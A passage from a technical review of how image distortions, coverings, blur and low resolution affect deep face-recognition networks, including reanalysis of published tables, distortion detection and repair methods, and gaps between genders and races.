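| MEDS: commercial | 24.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| PaSC: OpenFace | 39.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 22.6 |
| PaSC: VGG-Face | 54.3 or 31.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 24.0 |
| PaSC: LightCNN | 60.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 38.1 |
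| PaSC: L-CSSE | 61.2 | 43.1 | 36.9 | 29.4 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
| PaSC: commercial | 40.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

The eye band was the most harmful distortion on MEDS for every matcher. It cut LightCNN's GAR from 89.3% to 26.7%. If the threshold stayed the same, clean pairs alone contributed 22.3 percentage points of that 26.7%, and LightCNN accepted only about 6% of the genuine pairs in which at least one face had a band.

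On PaSC, the most damaging distortion was the eye band for OpenFace, bit noise for VGG-Face, and the forehead and brow mask for L-CSSE. For LightCNN, the eye band and the grid lines were almost equally damaging. Surprisingly, L-CSSE scored higher with the eye band on PaSC (39.1%) than with the same band on the easier police photographs (27.3%). Neither paper explains this.

The two clean scores for VGG-Face make its losses uncertain. Goswami and colleagues wrote in 2018 that grid lines lowered its GAR on PaSC by 28.1 points, but the scores in their table fall from 54.3 to 3.2, a loss of 51.1 points. The loss on MEDS in the same table is 28.1 points, so they appear to have copied the wrong figure.

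The journal version suggests another explanation. With a clean score of 31.2%, the loss on PaSC is 28.0 points, almost the figure given in 2018. The 2018 text also reports that bit noise lowered VGG-Face's score on PaSC by about 29 points, which fits a clean score of 31.2% much better than one of 54.3%. The losses in the 2018 text were therefore probably calculated from the lower clean score.

It is still unclear which clean score is right. In the journal version, Goswami and colleagues used 31.2% and 60.1% when they measured the effect of the distortions, but went back to 54.3% and 78.4% when they tested repairs. They may have rerun the clean photographs with a better set-up and kept the old scores for the distorted ones, in which case the 2018 table overstates VGG-Face's losses by 18 to 23 points. The other three networks have no such discrepancy in this table.

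### Why the two collections give opposite rankings

Averaging the two image-level and the three face-level distortions gives the following losses, in percentage points of GAR. The bracketed figure for VGG-Face uses the clean score from the journal version.

| Matcher | MEDS, image-level | MEDS, face-level | PaSC, image-level | PaSC, face-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | 20 | 29 | 29 | 25 |
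| VGG-Face | 31 (12) | 50 (32) | 52 (29) | 38 (15) |
| LightCNN | 14 | 36 | 33 | 29 |
| L-CSSE | 6 | 38 | 21 | 25 |
| Commercial | 6 | 10 | 19 | 34 |

The face-level distortions did more harm to all four networks on MEDS, but on PaSC the image-level distortions did more harm to all except L-CSSE. The choice of clean score for VGG-Face cannot change this ranking, because it shifts both of the network's losses by the same amount.

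The eye band accounts for much of the face-level average. Without it, the remaining face-level distortions on MEDS are still clearly worse than the image-level ones for VGG-Face, LightCNN and L-CSSE, but become slightly milder for OpenFace. On PaSC, every network keeps its ranking. The difference between the collections therefore doesn't come from the eye band alone.

Most of the difference between MEDS and PaSC comes from image-level distortions. With these distortions, LightCNN lost 15% of its clean GAR on MEDS and 55% on PaSC, OpenFace lost 30% and 74%, and L-CSSE lost 7% and 35%. Losses from face-level distortions differed much less between the datasets. LightCNN lost 40% on MEDS and 48% on PaSC, OpenFace lost 44% and 63%, and L-CSSE lost about 42% on both.

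Resolution could account for this. Goswami and colleagues describe the PaSC images as low in resolution and the MEDS images as better in quality. A one-pixel line or a flipped pixel takes up more of a small face, while an eye band hides the eyes at any resolution. If they added the distortions before resizing the images for the networks, shrinking a large photograph would also have averaged out some of the altered pixels.

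Some evidence supports this. Adversarial perturbations computed with existing methods also hurt VGG-Face much more on PaSC than on MEDS, so Goswami and colleagues tested the effect of resolution directly. They shrank the MEDS photographs by increasing amounts before altering them, and VGG-Face kept a steadily smaller share of its clean GAR. The test may have covered only adversarial perturbations, so it is indirect evidence about grid lines and bit noise.

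The collections differ in more than resolution. PaSC also includes distant faces and varied settings, and Sarıtaş and Ekenel later found that degradations that are harmless alone can reduce accuracy when combined. Adding grid lines to an already poor snapshot may have a similar effect. Whatever the cause, the reversal means that the more harmful kind of distortion can depend on the photographs as much as on the network.

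### How VGG-Face fell to 1.3%

Under bit noise on PaSC, VGG-Face's GAR was 1.3% at 1% FAR, barely better than the 1% that accepting pairs at random would give. About a quarter of the genuine pairs had no noise in either photograph, so the GAR should have been higher if noise only made genuine pairs look less alike.

The scores of those clean pairs cannot have changed, because the network received the same pictures as before. At the old threshold, it would still have accepted 54.3% of them, or about 13.6% of all genuine pairs, even if it had rejected every pair with a noisy photograph. With the lower clean score of 31.2%, the minimum is 7.8%, and the reported figure is far below both minimums.

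The threshold, which depends on the top 1% of impostor scores, must therefore have risen. Clean impostor pairs also scored the same as before, so the extra high scores must have come from impostor pairs with at least one noisy photograph. The new threshold was so high that at most about 5% of clean genuine pairs still passed.

This is a deduction from the table and the rule for altering images. Neither paper discusses the effect or reports the thresholds. The deduction also assumes that the researchers chose which images to alter at random from the whole collection, as they describe. If they had altered one image in every pair, no clean pairs would have remained and noise alone could explain the low score. The table may also contain a mistake, given the confusion over VGG-Face's clean scores.

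But the same pattern appears elsewhere in the table. VGG-Face scored 3.2% with grid lines on PaSC, below either minimum. With the eye band on MEDS it scored 10.9%, although clean pairs alone should have provided 15.0% or 19.6%, depending on the clean score. OpenFace scored 6.5% with the eye band on PaSC, against a minimum of 9.9%. Coverings, like noise, can apparently make a network rate different people as more similar. The table shows no sign of this for LightCNN and L-CSSE, which never fell below their minimum, but a smaller rise in their thresholds is still possible.

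Goswami and colleagues also found that many of VGG-Face's filters, the small pattern detectors that a convolutional network slides across a picture, responded mainly to the distortion. If noisy pictures of two different people produce similar responses to the noise, their embeddings will probably be more alike.

The consequences in a deployed system would differ from those in the table. A passport gate with a fixed threshold would accept genuine pairs of clean photographs as often as before, but it would also accept more than 1% of strangers. A test that resets the threshold to keep FAR at 1% avoids these extra false accepts but rejects more genuine pairs.

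### The comparison with the commercial matcher

Goswami and colleagues concluded that deep networks lose more accuracy than the commercial matcher when pictures have grid lines or noise, and less when something covers the face. The table supports the first part of that conclusion for OpenFace and VGG-Face on PaSC. Both matched or beat the commercial matcher on the 2018 clean scores, but scored far below it under grid lines and bit noise.

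The case that the networks are more fragile than the commercial matcher is weaker on MEDS. Before any distortion, the commercial matcher accepted only 24.1% of genuine pairs there, compared with 89% for LightCNN, so it had less room to fall and absolute losses are a poor sign of fragility. Grid lines lowered the commercial matcher's rate by 3 percentage points and LightCNN's by 9, but relative to their starting rates, the drops were 13% and 10%. Under bit noise, the relative drops were 40% and 20%. Every network also accepted more genuine pairs than the commercial matcher under all five distortions on MEDS.

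On undistorted images, all four networks did better on the police portraits than on the snapshots, as one would expect, but the commercial matcher strangely did much worse on the portraits.

Its scores of 0% under the eye band, worse than accepting pairs at random, are harder still to explain. Goswami and colleagues suggest that the matcher could not work with the small part of the face left visible in low-resolution PaSC images. That doesn't explain the result on MEDS, where image quality is better. Nor does it account for the clean quarter of pairs, which should have provided about 6% on MEDS and 10% on PaSC at the old threshold.

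The two zeros may result from how the matcher handled failures. If it could not find a face behind the band and returned the same high default score for every failed comparison, more than 1% of impostor pairs could tie for the highest score, and no threshold that kept FAR at 1% would accept any genuine pair. This is speculation, since the researchers don't describe how the matcher treated such photographs. They did find that an older face detector, Viola–Jones, located about 60% of the distorted faces on average, so detection failures were possible. The two zeros are best left out of any estimate of how much an eye band harms conventional face recognition.

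### Detecting a distorted photograph

The researchers then used the responses inside the network to recognise distorted photographs. They ran 40,000 clean photographs from another collection, Multi-PIE, through the network and recorded the average response of every unit in each layer. For a new photograph, they measured how far each layer's responses lay from these averages:

distance = Σ |a − m| / (|a| + |m|)

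Here a is a unit's response to the new photograph, m is its average response, and the sum runs over all the units in the layer. Dividing by the size of a and m prevents a few strongly responding units from dominating the result. Each intermediate layer yields one distance, so VGG-Face yields 20 and LightCNN yields 13. A separate classifier, trained on 10,000 clean and 10,000 distorted photographs, used these distances to decide whether a photograph was distorted.

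Half the images in each test set were distorted. The VGG-Face detector correctly classified 99.7% to 99.9% of PaSC images, depending on the distortion, and 84% to 87% of MEDS images. The LightCNN detector correctly classified 82% to 93% of PaSC images. On MEDS, its accuracy was about 92% for four of the distortions but only 68.4% for grid lines. Goswami and colleagues attribute LightCNN's lower accuracy to its having fewer layers. That could explain the PaSC results, but on MEDS the LightCNN detector was more accurate than the VGG-Face detector for every distortion except grid lines.

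A detector using a single well-chosen layer of VGG-Face reached 95.8% accuracy on PaSC and 79.3% on MEDS. General measures of image quality did much worse, partly because they classed many ordinary PaSC photographs as distorted. The researchers' method also had false alarms, mostly with very dark or very bright photographs.

These results apply to distortions that the classifier had seen in training. Goswami and colleagues later trained it only on adversarial perturbations and tested it on the five distortions. It classified 58.1% of MEDS images and 53.9% of PaSC images correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Two competing detectors did even worse, as they emphasise, but a classifier this close to guessing would be of little use against a kind of distortion it had not been trained on.

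### Repairing the comparison

Once the detector has flagged a photograph, the system can reject it or try to repair the comparison. Goswami and colleagues tried a two-step repair. They applied a median filter with a 5-by-5-pixel window, then used "selective dropout", which switches off the network's filters that react most strongly to distortion.

To find those filters, they took 10,000 Multi-PIE photographs, distorted 2,000 in each of the five ways, and compared every filter's response to the clean and distorted versions:

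sensitivity of a filter = Σ ‖response to distorted picture − response to clean picture‖

The researchers added up the filter sensitivities within each layer to find the worst-affected layers, then set the weights of the most sensitive filters in those layers to zero. The reported results for VGG-Face come from switching off 5% of the filters in each of three layers. The network needs no retraining.

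The journal version also includes tests of each step alone and results for a third collection, the Multiple Biometric Grand Challenge (MBGC). The MBGC photographs come in two sizes, and the table uses the larger, in which the eyes are 120 pixels apart. All figures are GAR percentages at 1% FAR.

| Network and collection | Clean | Distorted | Median filter only | Selective dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
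| VGG-Face, PaSC | 54.3 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 |
| VGG-Face, MEDS | 78.4 | 30.5 | 33.9 | 36.7 | 40.6 |
| VGG-Face, MBGC | 52.7 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 50.3 |
| LightCNN, PaSC | 60.5 | 25.9 | 28.6 | 31.1 | 36.2 |
| LightCNN, MEDS | 89.3 | 41.6 | 52.5 | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| LightCNN, MBGC | 88.5 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 82.1 | 86.4 |

Selective dropout helped a little more than the median filter in every case, and the two together helped most. On PaSC, VGG-Face recovered about 10 of the 40 points it had lost. If its true clean score was 31.2%, it had lost only about 17 points and recovered more than half of them. LightCNN recovered about 40% of its loss on MEDS and more than 80% on MBGC, where the distortions had done much less damage.

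The table gives a single distorted score for each collection, and this score is not the average of the five separate results. For LightCNN on MEDS, that average would be 62.4%, while the table shows 41.6%. The researchers may have mixed the distortions within one test set, but they don't explain the figure, so readers can't tell which distortions the repair helped with.

The median filter should help mainly against image-level distortions. A straight one-pixel line takes up only about 5 of the 25 pixels in a window, so the filter usually removes it, along with scattered flipped pixels. It cannot restore covered eyes. Median filtering was also one of the kinds of blur that lowered accuracy in the 2016 tests. Applying the repair only to flagged photographs avoids this loss for most clean ones.

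Selective dropout has a similar trade-off. When the researchers doubled the share of VGG-Face filters they switched off, from 5% to 10%, GAR on MEDS rose slightly, from 40.6% to 41.2%, but on PaSC it fell from 24.8% to 19.3%, about the same as with the median filter alone. The filters that react to distortion evidently also carry information about the face, and losing them seems to do more harm when the photographs are poor. Goswami and colleagues found that the repair could transfer between similar distortions, such as from grid lines to bit noise, but they left very different alterations to further research.

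## The 2021 study of distortions across gender and race

The 2018 study reported one score for everyone in a collection, so its averages could hide larger losses for some groups. Two of its researchers, Singh and Vatsa, later looked for such differences with colleagues at IIIT-Delhi and IIT Jodhpur. Their paper, *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2021), compared the effects of image-level and face-level distortions across gender and race under a single protocol.

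The researchers tested the 29-layer LightCNN-29, an ArcFace model, and two 50-layer networks, ResNet50 and SENet50. Most of their results come from MORPH, which has more than 54,000 photographs of about 13,000 people, taken under fairly constant conditions and labelled by gender and race. They repeated the gender tests on MUCT, which has 3,755 photographs of 131 men and 146 women. They used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs for each group. They balanced race when they compared men with women, and gender when they compared White with Black people.

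They distorted one photograph in each pair. The image-level distortions were:

- Gaussian blur with a σ of 2 to 4 pixels
- Gaussian noise with a σ of 10 to 40 brightness levels
- salt-and-pepper noise on 3% to 15% of pixels
- brightness multiplied by up to 3
- resolution reduced to between 96 by 96 and 28 by 28 pixels

For the face-level distortions, a program found 68 landmarks on each face and covered one of seven regions: the eyes, nose, mouth, forehead, left cheek, right cheek or the area a protective mask would cover. Each covering was applied at only one severity level.

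Majumdar and colleagues call their scores "verification accuracy" at a 1% false accept rate (FAR), but some are below 4%. Accuracy over equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs could not fall that low, because correctly rejecting 99% of the impostor pairs already gives almost 50%. The scores must therefore be genuine accept rates (GAR), the percentage of genuine pairs accepted, at 1% FAR.

Their measure of bias, the "degree of bias", is the standard deviation of the groups' scores. With two groups, it reduces to:

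degree of bias = |GAR₁ − GAR₂| / √2

LightCNN accepted 98.13% of men's genuine pairs and 92.00% of women's when the eyes were covered. The gap is 6.13 percentage points, and the degree of bias is 4.33. The gap is easier to interpret and also shows which group did worse. Neither figure measures false accepts, which can also differ between groups.

### Gaps between men and women

The table shows GAR at 1% FAR on MORPH, in percent, with men first and women second.

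| Distortion | LightCNN | SENet50 | ResNet50 | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 / 99.8 | 97.9 / 92.0 | 98.3 / 93.3 | 99.9 / 99.7 |
| Eyes covered | 98.1 / 92.0 | 70.7 / 48.4 | 52.3 / 48.1 | 96.1 / 86.1 |
| Nose covered | 94.2 / 79.8 | 74.6 / 61.3 | 71.1 / 62.3 | 92.4 / 75.0 |
| Mouth covered | 100.0 / 99.4 | 96.8 / 88.5 | 97.9 / 90.5 | 99.8 / 98.1 |
| Mask area covered | 95.2 / 82.4 | 68.4 / 54.1 | 66.3 / 37.1 | 92.0 / 69.0 |
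| Blur, σ = 3.4 | 96.9 / 91.4 | 60.8 / 49.5 | 74.1 / 56.8 | 93.7 / 85.8 |
| Blur, σ = 4 | 84.7 / 72.3 | 50.6 / 35.6 | 52.3 / 33.8 | 81.1 / 63.5 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 40 | 99.6 / 98.5 | 89.9 / 84.5 | 79.4 / 73.1 | 94.1 / 90.7 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 9% | 98.3 / 94.0 | 71.0 / 58.3 | 55.6 / 35.7 | 3.7 / 3.7 |
| 28 × 28 pixels | 98.9 / 95.2 | 65.1 / 44.5 | 63.8 / 45.3 | 9.6 / 13.9 |

LightCNN and ArcFace performed almost equally well on men and women in clean photographs, while SENet50 and ResNet50 had gaps of 5 to 6 points. The strongest blur widened the gap to between 12 and 19 points in every network. Covering the nose or the mask area also widened it in all four. Covering the mouth, forehead or a cheek had little effect on LightCNN and ArcFace.

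Gaussian noise widened the gaps between men and women, though less than blur did. ResNet50's degree of bias more than doubled, from 3.51 on clean images to 7.64 at a σ of 30. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the noise affects men and women equally, but they base this on the strongest setting, where the degree of bias was only 4.48.

A few gaps narrowed under distortion. SENet50's fell from 5.9 to 5.5 points under the strongest Gaussian noise, and ResNet50's fell from 5.0 to 4.2 when the eyes were covered. But a small gap at high severity can simply mean that the network fails for everyone. ArcFace had a gap of 16 points with salt-and-pepper noise on 3% of pixels and none at 9%, but at 9% it rejected more than 96% of genuine pairs from both groups.

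As in the 2016 tests, which kind of distortion looks worse depends on the severities compared. Comparing settings that lowered men's GAR by about the same amount is one way around this. For ArcFace, men's GAR was between 92% and 94% with a covered nose, a covered mask area, a blur of 3.4 or Gaussian noise of 40. Women's GAR was 75% with the nose covered and 69% with the mask area covered, but 86% under blur and 91% under noise. LightCNN shows a similar pattern.

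Face-level distortions did not widen the gender gap more than image-level distortions for ResNet50. Covered eyes and the strongest blur both reduced its GAR for men to about 52%, but the gender gap was 4 points with covered eyes and 18.5 points with blur. The evidence that face-level distortions widen the gap more is therefore limited to the two networks that did best on clean photographs.

### Gaps between White and Black people

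On clean photographs, every network's scores for White and Black people differed by at most 1 point. Brightening the photographs produced the largest gaps in the study. At 1.5 times the original brightness, ResNet50 accepted 79.3% of Black people's genuine pairs but only 28.0% of White people's. At twice the original brightness, ArcFace accepted 85.5% of Black people's genuine pairs and 43.8% of White people's.

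Clipping is a likely cause, as in the 2016 brightness tests, because light skin reaches the maximum pixel value sooner than dark skin. Majumdar and colleagues found that blur and salt-and-pepper noise also impaired recognition more for White people, while Gaussian noise affected both groups about equally.

Covering the nose had the opposite effect in three of the four networks. The figures are again GAR percentages at 1% FAR, first for White people and then for Black people.

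| Covered region | LightCNN | SENet50 | ResNet50 | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 97.8 / 93.3 | 62.5 / 62.1 | 54.0 / 52.0 | 95.2 / 90.0 |
| Nose | 94.8 / 85.4 | 77.2 / 55.4 | 67.7 / 69.5 | 90.5 / 80.8 |
| Mask area | 93.2 / 91.1 | 78.3 / 64.5 | 49.5 / 66.4 | 87.8 / 85.0 |

The paper's conclusion that distorted images put women and White people at a disadvantage fits blur, brightness and salt-and-pepper noise. However, covering the eyes or nose usually caused more errors for Black people than for White people.

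### Do the networks look at the wrong part of the face?

Majumdar and colleagues attribute the gaps to a shift in the regions the networks rely on. They overlaid the responses of each network's last convolutional layer on the photographs to show which regions produced the strongest ones. Under blur, LightCNN's strongest responses moved from the nose to the eyes for men, but from the eyes to the mouth for women. The covering tests had shown that the mouth matters less for recognition, so the researchers argue that performance fell more for women because the network had shifted to a less informative region. They explain the other distortions similarly.

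The covering tests support the part of this argument that says the eyes and nose matter more than the mouth. The evidence for the shift is weaker, because the maps show example faces and the paper doesn't report how often each shift occurred. The maps are also inconsistent for undistorted photographs. In the blur comparison, LightCNN's maps for these photographs highlight the nose for men and the eyes for women, but in the brightness comparison they show the reverse. Distortion can't explain this difference, so the maps probably vary a good deal from one photograph to another.

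A simpler explanation is that women's genuine and impostor scores were already closer together, and the near-perfect clean results hid this. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, measured the separation on clean MORPH photographs with

d′ = |μ_G − μ_I| / √((σ_G² + σ_I²) / 2)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the genuine (G) and impostor (I) scores. With their ArcFace model, d′ was 9.94 for Black men, 9.21 for White men, 8.40 for Black women and 8.35 for White women. A distortion that reduced the separation equally for everyone would push more of the women's genuine pairs below the threshold.

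If the scores follow bell curves, this effect could account for much of the gap under blur. In the 2021 study, ArcFace's GAR for men fell to 81.1% under the strongest blur. If women lost the same amount of separation from their clean results, their GAR would be about 69%, a gap of 12 points compared with the 17.5 observed. For the covered mask area, the same calculation gives a gap of 7 points, compared with the 23 observed. These estimates are rough because they depend on just 3 rejected pairs for men and 10 for women on clean photographs. But they suggest that the gap under blur comes mostly from a difference already present on clean photographs, while covering the lower face does some additional harm to the recognition of women.

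This explanation doesn't fully account for the race results either. Scores on undistorted images were about as good for Black people as for White people, yet covering the nose lowered Black people's scores more in three networks. As Majumdar and colleagues suggest, those networks may depend more on the nose when comparing Black people's faces.

### Blur and resolution in a gallery search

Bhatta, Pangelinan, King and Bowyer presented their study at a 2024 conference. They used the most recent MORPH photograph of each person as the probe and searched a gallery of older ones. An error occurred when a stranger's photograph scored higher than every gallery photograph of the right person. Because this does not depend on a threshold, the order of the groups can differ from their order in verification. Black women had a slightly higher d′ than White women in verification but a lower d′ in the search,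 partly because their gallery contained more people. When the researchers gave every group 2,797 people and one gallery photograph each, the difference between the two groups of women almost disappeared.

With ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace (another margin-based model), blur and low resolution lowered the scores of the right person but barely changed those of strangers. With ArcFace, the error rate for both groups of women exceeded 1% at a blur of σ = 5 and 10% at 28 by 28 pixels. The differences between men and women were much larger than those between Black and White people. Bhatta and colleagues aligned the photographs beforehand, so these figures exclude detection errors.

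Their low-resolution result also suggests that the ArcFace model in the 2021 study may not have been typical. That model accepted fewer than 14% of genuine pairs at 28 by 28 pixels. A search without a threshold can still find the right match when scores are low, but different weights or resizing methods could also have contributed to the difference.

Sunglasses produced a similar gender gap. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an app to add dark glasses to probe images of 575 White women and 575 White men. They measured how far sunglasses and blur each shifted the margin between the correct person's score and the highest score for anyone else. Sunglasses shifted it by 0.191 for women and 0.190 for men, and blur shifted it by 0.194 and 0.190. When they combined the two, AdaFace ranked the wrong person first for 26 women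 and 9 men. Women had more errors despite the similar shifts, as one would expect if they started with less separation between the scores.

Tian and colleagues chose the strength of the blur to match the effect of the sunglasses, so their test cannot show which kind of distortion is worse. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues studied a related task in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), predicting whether the person in a degraded probe is in the gallery, and found only slight differences between groups. Pangelinan, King and Bowyer report growing disparities in searches where the gallery photographs are also poor, in a paper for CVF's *5th Workshop on Image/Video/Audio Quality Assessment in Computer Vision* (2026).

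### Masks and other coverings by group

In *Fairness Under Cover*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2024) drew masks, sunglasses and other objects on one photograph in each pair from Racial Faces in the Wild, which has 6,000 pairs for each of four ethnic groups. They trained four networks with a margin-based loss. For one 50-layer network, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 78.7% on African faces and from 95.8% to 82.8% on Caucasian faces. The gap grew from 1.8 to about 4 points, but the ratio between the two groups' error rates fell from 1.42 to 1.23 because errors rose steeply for both groups.

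The ratio between women's and men's error rates also shrank under blur in the 2021 study. ArcFace rejected women's genuine pairs 3.3 times as often as men's on clean photographs, but 1.9 times as often under the strongest blur. Whether a study finds that a distortion increases bias can therefore depend on whether it measures the difference between the groups' error rates or their ratio.

Mamede and colleagues also quantified the kind of evidence that Majumdar and colleagues had taken from example maps, by calculating the share of a network's most influential pixels that lay on the covering. Among wrongly rejected genuine pairs, this share was highest for African faces in seven of eight tests. In one of those seven, it was 47.7% for African faces and 37.6% to 41.6% for the other groups.

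But this probably explains little of the accuracy gap between African and Caucasian faces. The networks wrongly rejected genuine pairs from these two groups at nearly the same rate, and most of the gap came from false accepts. In the false accepts, the share of influential pixels on the covering did not differ significantly between groups. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) reports a similar imbalance at low resolution, with false accept rates highest for African faces and lowest for Caucasian faces at every resolution tested. Training on low-resolution photographs did not reliably reduce the difference.

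*Mask-up* by Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2024) found much larger gaps when it tested nine open-source models on photographs with masks drawn on. ArcFace's accuracy differed by 87 points between Latino men in surgical masks and Black men in N95 masks. That gap reflects both group and mask type, since ArcFace also did worse on N95 masks overall. The researchers compared each masked picture with its unmasked original, so the test didn't measure false accepts or how well the models match two separate photographs.

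Covering a small part of an image can also lower similarity scores more for women than for men. In *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025), covering 1% of the image lowered a VGG-16 network's scores by 0.080 for men and 0.116 for women, and the drop was larger for women in almost every other test. None of these studies tested makeup, so they don't show how much of the gender gap it causes.

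## Blurred, low-resolution and sunglasses photographs in tests of newer models

A search of a photo gallery always returns a best match, even when the person in the probe photo is not in the gallery. This error is dangerous in police searches because the match must then be the wrong person. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), Bhatta and colleagues tried to detect such cases using an early model, FaceNet, and three later ones, ArcFace, AdaFace and TransFace. Their results can be used to compare the early model with the later ones under both image-level and face-level distortions.

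### Predicting whether a person is in the gallery

The method checks the ranks of the other photographs of the person whose picture ranked first. If that person is the one in the probe, their other photographs should also rank near the top. A stranger may rank first only because one photograph shares an expression, a beard or the lighting with the probe, and the stranger's other photographs will then tend to rank much lower. In an invented example, ranks of 2, 3 and 6 would suggest a correct match, and ranks of 40, 150 and 900 would suggest a stranger.

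Bhatta and colleagues ran two searches for every probe, one with four other photographs of the person in the gallery and one with those photographs removed. They trained a small neural network to use the ranks of three photographs to predict which kind of search had produced them. Half the cases came from each kind of search, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time.

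They altered only the probes. The image-level distortions were a Gaussian blur with a σ of 5, a reduction from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28, and simulated atmospheric turbulence, which warps and blurs a picture as hot air does. The face-level distortion was the digitally added sunglasses from the study by Tian and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, first for White women and then for White men, on MFAD, a collection of portraits from the University of Notre Dame.

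| Probe | FaceNet | ArcFace | AdaFace | TransFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 / 93.8 | 93.4 / 95.7 | 95.1 / 96.7 | 96.3 / 97.6 |
| Blurred | 73.8 / 71.9 | 82.3 / 83.7 | 95.7 / 94.3 | 95.7 / 95.2 |
| 28 × 28 pixels | 50.0 / 50.0 | 70.1 / 71.9 | 93.9 / 90.0 | 92.4 / 91.6 |
| Sunglasses | 73.0 / 74.8 | 78.6 / 83.3 | 95.1 / 94.8 | 93.3 / 96.2 |
| Turbulence | 83.5 / 82.9 | 85.4 / 85.2 | 92.1 / 96.0 | 95.9 / 96.4 |

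FaceNet's results on the shrunken probes were exactly 50.00% for both groups and for two of the four groups in MORPH. Random guessing would rarely produce exactly 50% so often, so the classifier probably gave the same answer in every case. FaceNet may have ranked strangers first even when the right person was in the gallery, which would leave the classifier nothing to learn from.

Averaged over men and women, FaceNet lost 22 percentage points to blur and 21 to sunglasses. ArcFace lost 12 and 14 points, while AdaFace and TransFace lost only about 1 or 2 points to each. The newer models were therefore much less affected by both distortions, but the gap between the two was already small for FaceNet. The size of this gap depends on the severities chosen. Shrinking the probe to 28 by 28 pixels harmed all four models more than sunglasses did.

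These percentages measure how often the classifier was right about whether the person was in the gallery, not how often the person was correctly identified. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model, group and type of probe, so each could adapt to its own distortion. A real system would have to detect how a probe had been degraded before choosing a classifier, and a classifier trained on clear probes might do much worse on blurred ones.

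The MFAD tests were also small. Each group had roughly 500 people with two searches each, and a fifth of the cases were held back for testing, so each percentage is based on about 200 cases. A difference of 1 point is about two cases, which makes the ranking of AdaFace and TransFace unreliable. The losses of FaceNet and ArcFace are far too large to be explained by the small sample.

AdaFace's advantage over ArcFace in the 2025 study may come more from modified data augmentation (altering training photographs to add variety) than from its loss function. The study used ready-made models that differed in more than their loss, and the AdaFace model had been trained with the modified augmentation. When Tian and colleagues compared the two losses using the same 100-layer architecture and the same training photographs, they found almost no difference. For women, sunglasses reduced the margin between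 the right person's score and the best stranger's score by 0.191 with AdaFace and 0.197 with ArcFace.

### Sunglasses matched to blur and low resolution

Tian and colleagues chose a blur (σ = 4.6) and a resolution (37 by 37 pixels) that each lowered the right person's scores by about as much as sunglasses did. The blurred and low-resolution portraits look poor to a human viewer, but those with sunglasses still look sharp.

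The table gives the loss of margin, measured with AdaFace, for the 575 women in their test, and the number of women for whom each model ranked a stranger first.

| Change to the probe | Loss of margin | AdaFace errors | ArcFace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0.191 | 3 | 0 |
| Blur, σ = 4.6 | 0.194 | 1 | 0 |
| 37 × 37 pixels | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses and blur | 0.370 | 26 | 21 |
| Sunglasses and 37 × 37 pixels | 0.336 | 19 | 21 |

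When two distortions occur together, the margin shrinks by nearly the sum of their separate effects, but errors grow much faster. A search fails only when its whole margin is gone. One distortion removes much of the margin without causing many errors, and a second then removes what is left in the weakest cases. A model that makes no errors with sunglasses alone may therefore have little margin left for a blurred camera image.

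Part of the loss comes from the mismatch between a probe with sunglasses and a gallery without them. When the researchers also added sunglasses to every gallery photograph, they recovered 28% to 38% of the lost margin, depending on the model and gender. The added sunglasses hid more of the gallery faces, so the recovery can't have come from extra information about the eyes and probably came from removing the mismatch.

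The same remedy, matching the gallery to the probe, may not work for image-level distortions. In the tests by Sarıtaş and Ekenel, combined degradations did more harm when they affected both photographs in a pair. The two results come from different tasks and measures, so they only weakly suggest that matching helps more with coverings than with poor image quality.

A more direct remedy is to train models on more photographs of people in sunglasses. Tian and colleagues estimated that about 116,000 photographs in WebFace4M, a training set of some 4 million, show people in dark sunglasses. They trained several models on subsets of 500,000 photographs, replacing ordinary pictures with sunglasses pictures until these made up 23% of the subset. The error rate for women in sunglasses fell by 43%, or by 57% with sunglasses pictures from an image generator, and the errors for men disappeared. Average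 accuracy on five standard benchmarks stayed at about 95%.

Some of the weakness to sunglasses therefore comes from a lack of suitable training examples. The experiment doesn't show whether these models also became better or worse at handling blur, so we can't tell from it whether training for one kind of distortion helps with the other.

### FaceMoE, a model trained for low resolution

Narayan and Patel (2026), in *FaceMoE*, took the opposite approach and trained a model specifically for tiny faces. A network further trained on low-resolution photographs can lose some of what it learned from good ones, a known problem they call catastrophic forgetting. It may even get worse at recognising the low-resolution ones. After further training on the TinyFace collection, a standard vision transformer ranked the right person first for 71.3% of TinyFace probes, down from 72.7%.

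Their remedy is a "mixture of experts". A transformer passes each patch of the face through a series of blocks, each of which contains a small feed-forward network. FaceMoE has three such networks, the experts, in place of one. A router computes a score for each expert and sends the patch to the two with the highest scores, z₁ and z₂. The output is a weighted sum of the two experts' results:

y = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x), where w₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) and w₂ = 1 − w₁

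Here x is the patch's current description, and f₁ and f₂ are the two chosen experts. Because each patch uses only two experts, further training should change some experts more than others and leave part of the original skill intact.

Narayan and Patel first trained the model on WebFace4M with the CosFace loss and two extra terms, which keep the router's scores small and spread the patches evenly among the experts. For TinyFace, they then trained it on 7,804 low-resolution photographs of 2,570 people, updating only the final layer for 10 rounds and then the whole network for 40.

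FaceMoE ranked the right person first for 76.2% of TinyFace probes. A version without experts or a router reached 75.1%, so the experts added only about 1 percentage point. The rest of FaceMoE's advantage over the standard transformer may come from the training procedure.

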